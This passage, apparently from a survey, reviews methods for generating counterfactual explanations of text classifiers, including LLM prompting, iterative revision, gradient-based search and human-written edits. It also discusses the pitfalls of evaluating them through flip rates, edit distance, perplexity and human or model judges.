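| GPT-4o, two-step | 93.6% / 0.39 | 62.5% / 0.19 | 66.6% / 0.09 |

The plain prompt usually flips more predictions, and the two-step prompt usually stays closer to the original. On IMDB, however, GPT-3.5 flipped 79% of predictions with the two-step prompt and only 59% with the plain prompt. On SNLI, Polyjuice had a higher flip rate (95.8%) than every LLM, but its edits were more than twice as large as those of GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

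Bhattacharjee and colleagues take the weak SNLI results as further evidence that LLMs struggle with inference. The scooter example suggests that the LLM may instead be reasoning correctly while the classifier is not. Some figures from Wang, Wang and Feldhus support this. They used FIZLE's plain prompt with Llama 3.3 70B and gave the same rewritten texts to BERT and RoBERTa. When the LLM had edited the premise, the rewrites flipped BERT's prediction 40% of the time and RoBERTa's 76%. For edited hypotheses, the figures were 53% and 82%. Since the texts were identical, the LLM's reasoning cannot account for the gap between the classifiers.

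FIZLE's tests also used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. These are the easiest texts for an LLM because the classifier's label and the correct one start out the same, but people who want an explanation are often more interested in the classifier's mistakes.

### A classifier with its labels swapped

When a classifier is accurate, an LLM can get a high flip rate just by rewriting each text so that its correct label changes. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, built a classifier for which this would not work. They trained a logistic regression classifier on IMDB reviews with the "positive" and "negative" labels swapped. It scored 17% on the ordinary test set. To change its prediction from "negative" to "positive", an LLM has to turn praise into criticism.

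The prompt listed words important to the classifier and included an instruction to adapt to the reversed labels. Even so, compared with results on an accurate BERT classifier, the flip rate fell from 94% to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 97% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 86% to 16% for Llama 2 7B. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that LLMs rely more on what they learned in training than on the classifier's reasoning.

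The comparison is imperfect because one classifier is a BERT model and the other a logistic regression, but this difference alone seems unlikely to explain such large drops. The test matters for ordinary classifiers too, even though nobody would deploy one that is wrong 83% of the time. Ordinary classifiers also make mistakes, and an explanation of a mistake has to reflect the label the classifier predicted rather than the correct one.

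### Putting important words into the prompt

One remedy is to tell the LLM which words the classifier relied on. FIZLE's two-step prompt asks the LLM itself for these words, and the resulting list can be poor. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025, *FITCF*) ran this prompt with Llama 3 8B on AG News and found that for 64.5% of the articles, the list included words that were not in the text.

Their method ZeroCF gets the list of words from a BERT classifier instead. BERT labels the text, and a feature attribution method scores how much each word contributed to the label. They tried four methods: simple gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME. LIME removes words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. The highest-scoring words then go into a zero-shot prompt.

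FitCF adds worked examples to the prompt, making it few-shot. It sorts the dataset into clusters of similar texts, picks texts near the centre of each cluster and uses ZeroCF to rewrite them. BERT then labels the rewrites, and FitCF discards any that keep their original label. It adds the remaining counterfactuals to the prompt, each paired with its original, along with the important words of the new text. The prompt has ten pairs for AG News and eight for SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews.

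With Llama 3 8B on AG News, FIZLE had a flip rate of 93.5%, ZeroCF between 93.5% and 98%, and FitCF between 94% and 96%, depending on the attribution method. ZeroCF and FitCF improved on FIZLE more clearly by making smaller edits. FIZLE's edit distance was 0.61 of the original's length, ZeroCF's 0.27 to 0.39, and FitCF's 0.19 to 0.23. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the flip rates were 21.5% for FIZLE, 17% to 25% for ZeroCF and 39% to 77% for FitCF. On SST-2 most of the flip rates were above 85%, and FitCF with Llama 3 reached 100%.

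Wang, Feldhus and colleagues had the LLM that wrote each text also label it, so these flip rates measure how often an LLM gave its own rewrite a new label, not how often BERT's prediction changed. This setup is closer to an LLM explaining its own predictions, which is a separate problem, and it makes the three LLMs hard to compare. The paper suggests that Qwen2.5-72B did badly on AG News because its better grasp of context makes it less prone to flipping labels, but the result could reflect how Qwen labels texts rather than how it rewrites them.

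The paper also describes FitCF as consistently better than ZeroCF, but ZeroCF has the higher flip rate in several cases. With SHAP and Llama 3 on AG News, for instance, the flip rate was 98% for ZeroCF and 94% for FitCF.

Most of FitCF's advantage seems to come from the worked examples. Halving their number lowered Qwen2.5-72B's flip rate on AG News by at least about 25 percentage points, whichever attribution method was used to pick the important words. Leaving those words out lowered the rate by 2 to 5 points with three of the four attribution methods, but by 35.5 points with simple gradients.

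Nguyen and colleagues used the target classifier itself to choose the important words, and found even less benefit. Their method, classifier-guided generation, marks the 25% of words with the largest gradients and gives them to the LLM with one worked example. On SNLI, this slightly lowered the flip rate for all three LLMs they tested. The share of important words the LLMs changed did rise, from at most 40% to between 70% and 75%, but they often deleted the words or replaced them with near-synonyms. For example, Llama 2, asked to make a pair about a man "standing" outside a laundromat neutral, wrote that he "stands" there.

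Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the words supporting the current label may not be the ones that would produce a different label. For example, adding a detail can make a hypothesis neutral, but no attribution method can highlight a word that isn't in the text.

### Having the classifier pick from several drafts

Nguyen and colleagues had more success with a simpler method, classifier-guided validation. The LLM writes n drafts of the counterfactual, the classifier f labels them all, and the program returns

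$$\arg\min_{\hat{x}_i:\,f(\hat{x}_i)=y'} d(\hat{x}_i,x),$$

which is the draft with the target label and the smallest word-level edit distance d from the original x. If no draft has the target label, the program returns the draft closest to the original. They used five drafts for IMDB and ten for SNLI.

The table gives the flip rate and the average number of changed words for Llama 3.1 8B and three other methods. FLARE is an earlier method that prompts an LLM to identify the abstract features behind a label, then find the words that express them, and finally edit those words. CREST, like MiCE, masks words and uses T5 to fill the gaps.

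| Method | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, one worked example | 93% / 46.2 | 45% / 5.3 |
| One draft, with important words | 94% / 45.4 | 40% / 4.4 |
| Best of several drafts | 99% / 34.6 | 84% / 3.7 |
| Best of several, with important words | 100% / 32.7 | 73% / 3.3 |
| MiCE | 100% / 38.5 | 85% / 5.6 |
| CREST | 71% / 70.5 | 39% / 3.5 |
| FLARE | 89% / 39.4 | 20% / 2.2 |

Choosing among drafts nearly doubled Llama 3.1's flip rate on SNLI and brought it level with MiCE, while making smaller edits and without training an editor. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1's flip rate reached 87%. Supplying the important words again made the SNLI result worse. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 2 showed the same pattern.

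Some of this gain comes from having more attempts. But if every draft had an independent 45% chance of success, all ten would fail for only about 0.3% of texts (0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.003), whereas about 16% had no successful draft. The failures must therefore be concentrated in particular texts, for which the LLM probably keeps making similar edits that don't change the classifier's prediction.

Choosing among drafts also helped with the swapped labels, where Llama 3.1 flipped 76% of predictions and GPT-4o-mini 79%. Adding the important words reduced these figures to 46% and 54%, possibly because the LLMs replaced the listed words with their usual opposites, which is the wrong direction for a classifier with swapped labels.

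Like MiCE's search, and unlike a single prompt, this method guarantees that any flip it reports is real. But it tests only the edits the LLM proposes, so it may miss a classifier's reliance on a word that no person would think to change.

### Revising a draft until it works

iFlip, the method of Wang, Wang and Feldhus, gives the LLM another chance after each failure. The LLM writes a draft and the target classifier labels it. If the draft has the target label, iFlip stops. Otherwise the LLM receives the original, the failed draft and some feedback, and writes a new version, up to five times.

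The feedback can take several forms:

- **Confidence** is the probability that the classifier gave to the label it predicted.
- **Attribution** is a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, according to SHAP, LIME or one of two other methods.
- **Verbal feedback** is a critique that the LLM writes of its own draft, with suggestions for reaching the target label.

A combined version uses confidence, SHAP and verbal feedback. Verbal feedback alone gives the LLM no new information about the classifier except that the draft failed.

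The baselines were FIZLE's plain prompt, the important-words prompt of Nguyen and colleagues limited to one draft, and Causal What-Ifs, an earlier method in which the LLM repeatedly revises its draft without outside feedback. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B and a BERT classifier, and list the flip rate followed by the similarity in meaning to the original, which has a maximum of 1.

| Method | IMDB | AG News | SNLI, premise edited | SNLI, hypothesis edited |
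|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, plain | 92.4% / 0.87 | 41.6% / 0.71 | 40.2% / 0.90 | 53.4% / 0.93 |
| Important words | 88.7% / 0.87 | 52.6% / 0.69 | 30.7% / 0.85 | 27.1% / 0.94 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% / 0.79 | 63.6% / 0.46 | 37.2% / 0.82 | 42.0% / 0.90 |
| iFlip, verbal feedback | 99.6% / 0.90 | 90.0% / 0.53 | 56.6% / 0.82 | 68.0% / 0.86 |

Across the study's three LLMs, iFlip's flip rate was on average 79% higher than the baselines' in relative terms, and its similarity was about 5% lower. iFlip counts flips more loosely, so the scooter example would count as a success even though it ended at entailment instead of contradiction. Three people rated ten AG News rewrites from each method and preferred iFlip's to those of two baselines, but this is a very small sample.

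iFlip's advantage over FIZLE may not come from its feedback. With OLMo 2 7B on AG News, FIZLE flipped 31% of predictions, and iFlip without any feedback flipped 74%. Telling the LLM that randomly chosen words were important raised this to 79%, while the words picked by SHAP gave 80% and those picked by LIME gave 73%. When the LLM edited SNLI premises, random words (67%) did better than any single type of real feedback. Having several attempts and a classifier to check them seems to matter more than the content of the feedback.

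The wording of the opening prompt may matter too. On IMDB, iFlip with OLMo 2 needed only 0.13 revisions per review on average, so nearly all of its successes came from the first draft. Its success rate was more than 96%, while FIZLE, which writes only one draft, reached 58.5% with the same LLM. Feedback can't explain that difference, but the opening prompts might, since iFlip's is shorter than FIZLE's and includes a hint about the task.

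Plain prompting with FIZLE can flip more predictions than iFlip. With RoBERTa as the classifier and Llama 3.3 editing SNLI premises, FIZLE flipped 76% of predictions, while the three tested versions of iFlip flipped between 67% and 73%. iFlip also takes longer. On AG News with OLMo 2, it took 17.9 hours with verbal feedback and 7.3 hours with confidence feedback.

### A contradiction that became neutral again

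iFlip's rule of stopping at the first success turns out to be important. To test it, Wang, Wang and Feldhus also ran iFlip for all five rounds regardless of the result. In one SNLI example from this experiment, the premise is "Man in robe making designs on dirt ground" and the hypothesis is "A man making designs in the dirt outside". The classifier labelled the pair neutral, and the LLM had to rewrite the hypothesis to make it a contradiction.

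| Round | What the LLM did to the hypothesis | Words | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 8 | Neutral |
| 1 | Changed "outside" to "outdoors" | 8 | Neutral |
| 2 | Wrote a new sentence about a man cleaning a spotless carpet indoors | 9 | Contradiction |
| 3 | Added that there is also a man in a robe making designs on the ground outside | 23 | Neutral |
| 4 | Added that this is "in total contradiction to the original scene" | 46 | Neutral |
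| 5 | Rewrote the two scenes and explained how they contrast | 40 | Neutral |

The edit in round 2 worked, but it kept only the words "A man". Changing just "man" to "woman" would probably have contradicted the premise.

The classifier's return to neutral in round 3 is reasonable because the new hypothesis agrees with the premise about the man in the robe and adds a second man, whom the premise neither mentions nor rules out. The prompt may have caused this change. Once a draft has flipped the label, iFlip prompts the LLM to bring the text as close to the original as possible while keeping the new label. The LLM restored the original scene but left the carpet in. By round 4 it was stating the target label in the hypothesis, which does not affect whether the premise contradicts the hypothesis.

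This happened often. With OLMo 2 and confidence feedback, running all five rounds reduced the flip rate from 83% to 56% for SNLI hypotheses and from 96% to 68% for IMDB. Possible solutions include stopping early or, as Nguyen and colleagues do, keeping every draft and returning the closest one that flipped.

### Heavy edits and long texts

Early stopping doesn't help when no draft succeeds. In another SNLI example, the premise describes a ballerina standing on the toes of one foot, and the hypothesis is "The ballerina hates this". The classifier labelled the pair a contradiction, and the target label was neutral. Over five rounds, the LLM added a solo performance, a sunrise and finally a crowded beach with a view of skyscrapers to the premise. The premise grew from 22 words to 74, but the prediction never changed. Many readers would already call the original pair neutral, so knowing what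 makes a pair neutral didn't help the LLM change the classifier's prediction.

Heavy editing also makes some successful flips uninformative. In one AG News example, a mining company wins an appeal against a hostile takeover. iFlip changed the prediction from business to world news on the second attempt, but by then the article no longer mentioned the takeover and was about the United Nations and international stability. Like TCE-Search's fallback text, a different story is little help in explaining the original prediction. Wang, Wang and Feldhus found that similarity to the original falls faster after the fourth round, and they suggest stopping after three or four rounds when that similarity matters.

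Smaller edits can produce implausible text and still fail to change the classifier's label. FIZLE changed the headline "IBM Claims Computing Crown" to "IBM Claims Tennis Crown" and described the company as a tennis giant with the world's fastest serve, but the classifier still labelled the text science and technology.

Long texts can exceed an LLM's input limit. Llama 2 accepts up to 4,096 tokens, so ten worked examples of IMDB reviews did not fit in the prompt, and using five instead of one reduced its flip rate from 94% to 81% even when the classifier chose among the drafts. Newer LLMs accept much longer prompts. The classifier's input limit can also make long texts harder to flip. In the iFlip experiments, BERT classified long reviews in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and took a majority vote, so changing one decisive sentence may not be enough to change the majority.

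The LLMs in these four studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow an instruction to make minimal changes more closely. The one comparison across model generations, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, gives mixed evidence. On SNLI, newer OpenAI models flipped more predictions while staying close to the original text. On AG News, GPT-4o flipped 90% of predictions compared with 84% for GPT-4, but its rewrites were less similar in meaning to the originals (0.41 compared with 0.65).

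## Comparing methods by automatic scores

Researchers who introduce a method usually choose their own datasets, measures and competing methods, so their scores are hard to compare. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) lists four such papers, no two of which used the same set of datasets or the same set of measures. Since 2024, several groups have run different methods on the same classifier and texts. Methods that search with the classifier's gradients usually flip more predictions, while language models write more natural text but often fail to flip the label. How strong this pattern looks depends on who counts the flips, which outputs the researchers leave out and what they accept as natural.

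### Three comparisons on shared classifiers

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane) tested five methods on BERT classifiers for SST-2 and QNLI, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence that may or may not contain the answer. HotFlip, an adversarial attack from 2018, swaps in the tokens that change the prediction most, regardless of how the result reads. The study used a simpler version of CLOSS that keeps the Shapley values but does not tune the embeddings, and it ran FIZLE's prompts on GPT-4 Turbo. Each table cell gives the flip rate, the similarity to the original (one minus the normalised edit distance) and the median perplexity under GPT-2.

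| Method | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% / 0.86 / 653 | 88% / 0.92 / 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% / 0.75 / 489 | 99% / 0.95 / 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% / 0.53 / 139 | 39% / 0.69 / 80 |
| FIZLE, plain | 88% / 0.70 / 277 | 42% / 0.77 / 69 |
| FIZLE, two-step | 85% / 0.72 / 312 | 26% / 0.85 / 80 |

On SST-2, a different method scores best on each measure. HotFlip makes the smallest edits, but it fails to flip the label of 37% of the sentences and has the highest perplexity of the five methods. CLOSS flips the label of nearly every sentence but changes more of the text than HotFlip. Polyjuice has the lowest perplexity. It also has the lowest flip rate, as expected, because it isn't designed to produce a particular label.

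The trade-off is weaker on QNLI, where CLOSS beats HotFlip on all three measures. A better search can evidently improve one score without worsening another. FIZLE keeps its advantage in perplexity but flips fewer than half of the predictions. McAleese and Keane suggest that on such tasks, a method needs the classifier's gradients to reliably identify which tokens matter to it. Polyjuice often generated only a question, so McAleese and Keane had to add the answer sentence before the classifier could label the pair.

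The CEval benchmark covers MiCE, CREST, a prompted Llama 2 and GBDA, an adversarial attack that also tries to keep the text fluent. It uses SNLI and 488 IMDB reviews for which human-written counterfactuals exist, with BERT as the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues add a measure for edits that nearly succeed, the average rise in the probability of the target label:

$$\Delta P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(P(y'_i\mid c_i)-P(y'_i\mid x_i)\big).$$

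With two labels, raising the target label's probability from 0.05 to 0.45 adds 0.40 to the sum without flipping the prediction, whereas raising it from 0.48 to 0.52 counts as a complete flip but adds only 0.04. CEval found no method that did well on every measure. The methods that did best on flips and closeness often produced worse text, while the LLM produced better text but did worse on flips and closeness.

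CEval used GPT-3.5 to grade text quality, which may favour text from other LLMs. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, found that GPT-4 rated its own counterfactuals higher than others. They suspect that its safety training caused this, because its own texts contained nothing harmful.

*Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) compares RELITC, Polyjuice and PPLM (the GPT-2 steering method that GYC builds on) in a specialist field. Its RoBERTa classifier labels sentences from the US central bank as dovish (pointing to looser policy), hawkish (tighter) or neutral.

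| Method | Flip rate | Edit distance | Perplexity | Perplexity, edited ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELITC | 74% | 0.14 | 101 | 1.67 |
| PPLM | 51% | 0.69 | 37 | 0.78 |
| Polyjuice | 34% | 0.31 | 91 | 1.80 |

Each method generated up to five versions of a sentence. If any succeeded, Dobiczek and colleagues kept the one with the highest probability of the target label. Allowing several attempts raises all three flip rates, so they are not comparable with rates from a single attempt. The newest text generator in any of these comparisons is GPT-4o, from 2024.

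### Who counts the flip

In these comparisons, an edit counts as a flip if it changes the target classifier's prediction, which is the right test when the aim is explanation. Training data needs edits that change the true label. Only people can confirm that change, but researchers often use another model to check it instead.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. Five LLMs rewrote texts from three datasets using FIZLE's two-step prompt and FLARE. The judges included the LLM that had written the text, a larger LLM of the same family, unrelated LLMs, and BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on the dataset in question. Ninety people also labelled samples of 45 rewrites. For one of the writers, Qwen2.5-14B with FIZLE, the judges counted these flips among the 45:

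| Judge | AG News | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 26 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (the writer) | 26 | 42 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (same family) | 31 | 44 | 36 |
| Phi-4 14B (unrelated) | 32 | 42 | 39 |
| Mistral Large (unrelated) | 28 | 42 | 37 |
| BERT, trained on the dataset | 12 | 39 | 33 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the dataset | 12 | 39 | 26 |

The same 45 news articles have a flip rate of 84% or 27%, depending on the judge. Adding a fixed amount can't correct for this, because the models' flip counts are too low on AG News and too high on SST-2.

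Accuracy on ordinary texts is a poor guide to choosing a judge. BERT is 95% accurate on AG News and Phi-4 only 80%, yet Phi-4's count is much closer to people's. Rewritten news often mixes the old topic with the new one. For example, Llama 3 70B turned a baseball report into supposed business news where the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters". A classifier trained on real articles may give more weight to the many baseball words that remain.

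Wang, Nguyen and colleagues scored each kind of judge by dividing the number of times it came closest to people's judgments by the number of times it was furthest from them. Unrelated LLMs that weren't trained on the dataset scored highest, at 2.17, and classifiers trained on it scored lowest, at 0.54. Even the best judges differed from people's judgments by almost 23 percentage points on average.

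This comparison uses only totals. Suppose that, out of 45 texts, a model labels texts 1 to 30 as flips and people label texts 16 to 45 as flips. Both flip rates are 67%, but the labels agree on only 15 texts. A judge with the right total could still mislabel a large share of the training data.

The human count has problems too. People judged all 450 SNLI rewrites successful, across five LLMs and both methods, even though the annotators' agreement with each other was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect). Wang, Nguyen and colleagues think the annotators reacted to conspicuous inserted words. The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile, because 90 people judging 15 texts each would give 1,350 judgements, or one per text in the study, while the paper reports at least two per text. On SNLI, at least, the gap between models and people may come from the human judgements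 rather than the models.

### Scoring only the successes

Some studies measure edit size only for edits that worked. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) first filters out failed outputs, such as a lone full stop or a text far shorter than the original, and then reports edit distance only for valid counterfactuals. It also reports the share of texts that pass each step, which readers need to interpret the distances.

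Suppose method A flips 90 of 100 reviews and method B flips only the 40 easiest. Both change five words in each easy review, and A changes 20 words in each of the other 50 it flips. Averaged over the reviews each method flips, B changes five words and A changes 13.3. B looks more precise only because its average excludes the 50 harder reviews that A flips and B doesn't.

Dobiczek and colleagues scored all outputs and then successes alone. They report no major differences, but one ranking reversed. Their implausibility score is the average distance, in the classifier's embedding space, between a counterfactual and real sentences with the target label. Polyjuice is the worst of the three methods over all outputs, at 33.6, but the best over successes alone, at 29.1, while RELITC stays at about 33.3. Polyjuice had the lowest flip rate, so keeping only successes removed most of its outputs.

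Keeping the failures creates the opposite distortion. A program that returns the review unchanged has an edit distance of zero and perfect fluency relative to the original. This may be why PPLM's average edit distance rose from 0.69 to 0.76 when failures were excluded, and Polyjuice's from 0.31 to 0.36. A fairer comparison would use the texts that every method flipped and report the failures separately.

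Researchers can also filter the inputs. *CREST* restricts its NLI comparison to entailment and contradiction because neutral pairs are subtle, so the scores leave out a label that has proved hard for later methods to produce.

### When low perplexity means bland text

Names, figures and technical terms are hard for a language model to predict, so dropping them can lower a rewrite's perplexity. McAleese and Keane noticed this effect on SST-2, where making more changes was associated with higher perplexity for methods that substitute words but lower perplexity for methods that rewrite the sentence with a language model. They attribute Polyjuice's score of 139 to how much its sentences differed from the originals.

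PPLM is a clearer case. Its ratio of 0.78 means that GPT-2 predicted the edited sentences better than the central bank's own. One original sentence ended by reporting that economic expansion was "still robust". PPLM replaced that ending with an official-sounding phrase about securities not covered by "the exchange act", so the sentence no longer mentioned the economy. PPLM also writes to a fixed length, so it often stops mid-sentence. Human raters ranked the three methods in the reverse of their perplexity order, with PPLM last.

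The methods kept the same order by perplexity when Dobiczek and colleagues replaced GPT-2 as the scoring model with two others, one of them trained on financial text. PPLM also uses GPT-2 to write, but this doesn't seem to explain its advantage.

### Editing a text and editing it back

Minimality scores can rank methods but do not measure how far any of them is from the smallest possible edit. *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals* (Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by feeding a method's output back into it, as translators sometimes check a translation by translating it back. The earlier text serves as a stand-in for the unknown right answer.

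Let the method turn x into c, which flips the prediction, and then turn c into b, which restores the original label. The original x also has that label, so the second step has a known solution at distance dist(c, x). If the method is minimal, b can be no further from c than x is. Any excess,

$$\max\{0,\ \mathrm{dist}(c,b)-\mathrm{dist}(c,x)\},$$

is a lower bound on how many unnecessary changes the method made on the way back. For example, a method changes "loved" to "hated" in the film review and then, on the way back, writes "I adored this charming film from start to finish". The return took two changes when restoring "loved" would have taken one, so the method missed by at least one word.

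This test can show that a method makes larger edits than necessary, but it can't show that the edits are minimal. A method that changes 30 words in each direction has an excess of zero, even if changing one word would have been enough both times. The test also requires a distance that is the same in both directions. The number of changed words works, but dividing it by the length of the starting text doesn't, because the two steps may start from texts of different lengths.

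### Why strange text makes a poor explanation

A classifier learns from text that people wrote, and its training doesn't determine how it should label text unlike anything people write. If an edit produces such text and the prediction changes, either the changed word or the strangeness of the new text could have caused it.

Suppose a classifier gives the film review "I loved this romantic film from start to finish" a 0.98 probability of being positive, and deleting "loved" lowers the probability to 0.60. If deleting the neutral word "to" instead lowers it by 0.20, perhaps half of the 0.38 drop from deleting "loved" comes from broken grammar. Replacing "loved" with "watched" would remove the praise and keep the sentence grammatical.

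How a classifier responds to odd text is still a fact about the classifier, and it matters to anyone defending against attackers, who can send odd text. But it doesn't explain why the classifier labelled an ordinary review positive.

The same worry applies to tests that erase the words an explanation marks as important and check whether the prediction changes. Ge, Liu and colleagues argue in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) that erasure has a built-in bias, and they use counterfactual samples to reduce it.

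Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, compared the two kinds of probe. Standard LIME deletes random sets of words and finds the word weights w that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi(x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-w\cdot z_i\big)^2.$$

Here $x_i$ is a damaged text, $z_i$ records with ones and zeros which of the original words remain, and π gives more influence to texts near the original. The fitted weights are the explanation. LIME-LLM instead has an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill the gaps while keeping every other word. It uses 20 probes per text. The LLM tries to keep the predicted label in half of them and to change it in the other half.

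The test used 150 texts that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, 50 from each of three datasets. HateXplain contains hateful and offensive posts, and CoLA contains sentences with grammatical errors. The score is the probability that a method gives a word people marked as important a higher weight than a word they did not mark, so guessing scores about 0.5.

| Method | Probe | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
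|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Deletes words | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | Deletes words | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | Paraphrases freely | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | Fills chosen gaps | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| Integrated Gradients | None (uses gradients) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |

Fluent rewording seems to help only when the rest of the text stays fixed. LIME-LLM scores highest on all three datasets, which Mihaila and colleagues take as support for fluent probes. LLiMe's paraphrases are also fluent, but LLiMe scores lower than SHAP, which deletes words, on all three datasets, and lower than even LIME on SST-2. Free paraphrasing changes many things at once, so LLiMe's weights cannot separate one word's effect from another's.

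LIME's low scores are also odd. If broken text only added noise, LIME would score near 0.5, but on CoLA it ranks the marked words below the unmarked ones about three times out of four. Either broken text pushes the classifier in a consistent direction or the scoring method puts LIME's weights at a disadvantage. The advertised improvement of up to 135% is relative to this low score.

LIME-LLM is also more likely than LIME to mask words that already look important, and its prompt tells the LLM not to replace them with synonyms when the aim is to change the label. A cleaner test would mask the same words in both conditions and vary only whether the LLM fills the gaps. The published variations change the LLM and the weighting π but don't include this comparison.

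Agreement with human annotators is also a doubtful measure of whether an explanation is accurate. If a classifier relied on the word "horror", an accurate method would give that word a high weight and get a lower score for it, because no annotator would have marked the word.

### A faithfulness score without access to the classifier

Scores meant to measure the classifier's reasons more directly can also fail. In a smaller experiment on 25 sentences, Dobiczek and colleagues added GPT-4o as a fourth method. Its prompt contained sample sentences from the original and target classes and a limit of five changes, but no information on which words the classifier relied on. GPT-4o had the highest flip rate, 88%, and the highest faithfulness score, 0.36, compared with 0.32 for RELITC, which uses the classifier to choose its gaps. Dobiczek and colleagues explain that the faithfulness score depends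 heavily on how often a method succeeds, and they doubt that GPT-4o's edits reveal much about the classifier.

Flip rate, edit distance and fluency do not identify which changed words caused a prediction to flip. If an LLM changes a film review to "I hated this horror film from start to finish" and the prediction flips, all three scores are the same whether the classifier reacted to "hated" or only to "horror".

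## Studies with people: how they write and judge counterfactual texts

Automatic scores can rank programs, but they don't show how a person would edit the same text or whether the edits help anyone understand a classifier. Researchers have paid people to rewrite reviews and sentence pairs to see how they edit. They have also tested whether counterfactual texts are useful by asking people to rate them or use them to predict a classifier's output.

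### Paying people to reverse a review

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected edits through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They accepted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. The published data contains edits from 518 people.

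Kaushik and colleagues asked workers to edit IMDB reviews so that the opposite label fit, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. They left out the longest 20% of reviews, drew 2,500 from the rest and gave each one to two workers. Over four weeks, the researchers read every rewrite and rejected about 2% because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable rewrite. For each of the other 2,440, the researchers picked one acceptable rewrite at random.

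They also drew 2,500 pairs from SNLI. Workers rewrote each hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, leaving the premise unchanged. In a separate task, they rewrote the premise for each of those labels and left the hypothesis unchanged. Three other workers then checked each new pair. The researchers accepted unanimous verdicts and decided the remaining cases themselves. They discarded about 9% of the data.

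In the pilot studies, a review took about five minutes to rewrite and an SNLI sentence about four. Workers earned $0.65 per rewrite and $0.15 per check, and the rewrite rate works out to $7.80 an hour for reviews. The whole project cost $10,778.14. At five minutes each, rewriting 5,000 reviews takes more than 400 hours, which helps explain the interest in programs that write the edits. Wu and colleagues claim that Polyjuice needs about 70% less annotation effort than writing counterfactuals by hand.

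### Eight kinds of edit

Kaushik and colleagues found eight common kinds of edit in the reviews: replacing modifiers, inserting modifiers, inserting phrases, weakening a statement with qualifiers, presenting a fact as something hoped for, suggesting sarcasm, changing the perspective and changing the rating. To present a fact as a hope, one worker changed the description of a world from "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another suggested sarcasm by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and adding "who are they kidding?" A third raised a rating from 3 stars to 8 and changed one of the "worst" scenes in a sports movie to one of the "wildest".

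Programs such as RELITC and CLOSS can't make several of these edits because they can only substitute one token for another. The worker who raised the rating also had to make the rest of the review positive, whereas MiCE changed 7/10 to 4/10 without changing the praise.

The workers probably changed more words than necessary. When they made positive reviews negative, "movie" and "film" were among the words they most often removed and most often inserted, though neither word expresses an opinion. The workers likely rewrote whole phrases containing these words, but the counts may also be high because both words are very common in film reviews.

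### Two editors, two different edits

Because two people rewrote each review, Kaushik and colleagues could measure how often they changed the same places. If A and B are the sets of places that the two editors changed, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

For example, if two editors each change ten words and four of these are the same, they have changed 16 different words between them, so the similarity is 4/16, or 25%. The average over all reviews was almost exactly 25%.

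| Places compared | Up to 50 tokens | 151–200 tokens | 301–329 tokens | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements | 35.6% | 17.2% | 11.6% | 19.3% |
| Insertions | 27.7% | 12.2% | 7.6% | 14.3% |
| Both together | 41.6% | 23.4% | 16.2% | 25.5% |

Agreement between editors falls as reviews get longer, probably because the opinion in a long review appears in more places that editors could change. Agreement is higher when both types of change are counted together than when either is counted alone, which suggests that editors sometimes chose the same place but one replaced a word and the other inserted one.

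These figures are well above chance. Two people who each picked 15% of the words at random would have a similarity of about 8%. But the measure compares only which words the editors changed, not what they replaced them with. If one changes "loved" to "hated" and the other changes it to "endured", that counts as perfect agreement.

Two people with the same instructions usually produce different counterfactual edits of a review, and both can be reasonable, so one person's edit is a poor standard for judging a program's. The formal definition of a counterfactual text, which asks for the nearest text with the target label, makes it sound as though each review has only one correct answer.

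Low agreement also limits what the edits reveal about language. Kaushik and colleagues say that comparing originals with rewrites gives insight into which aspects of a text are causally relevant to its label. This is fair for the words an editor changed, but a word one editor left alone may still matter, since the other editor may well have changed it.

### Telling edited reviews from originals

Kaushik and colleagues wanted to train classifiers on the rewrites, but a classifier might learn to recognise edited texts and treat them differently. To see how recognisable the edits were, they trained several classifiers to tell originals from rewrites. On IMDB, where guessing would score 50%, BERT was right 77.3% of the time. Two simpler classifiers that use only word frequencies scored 67.4% and 69.2%, so some of the differences must lie in individual words.

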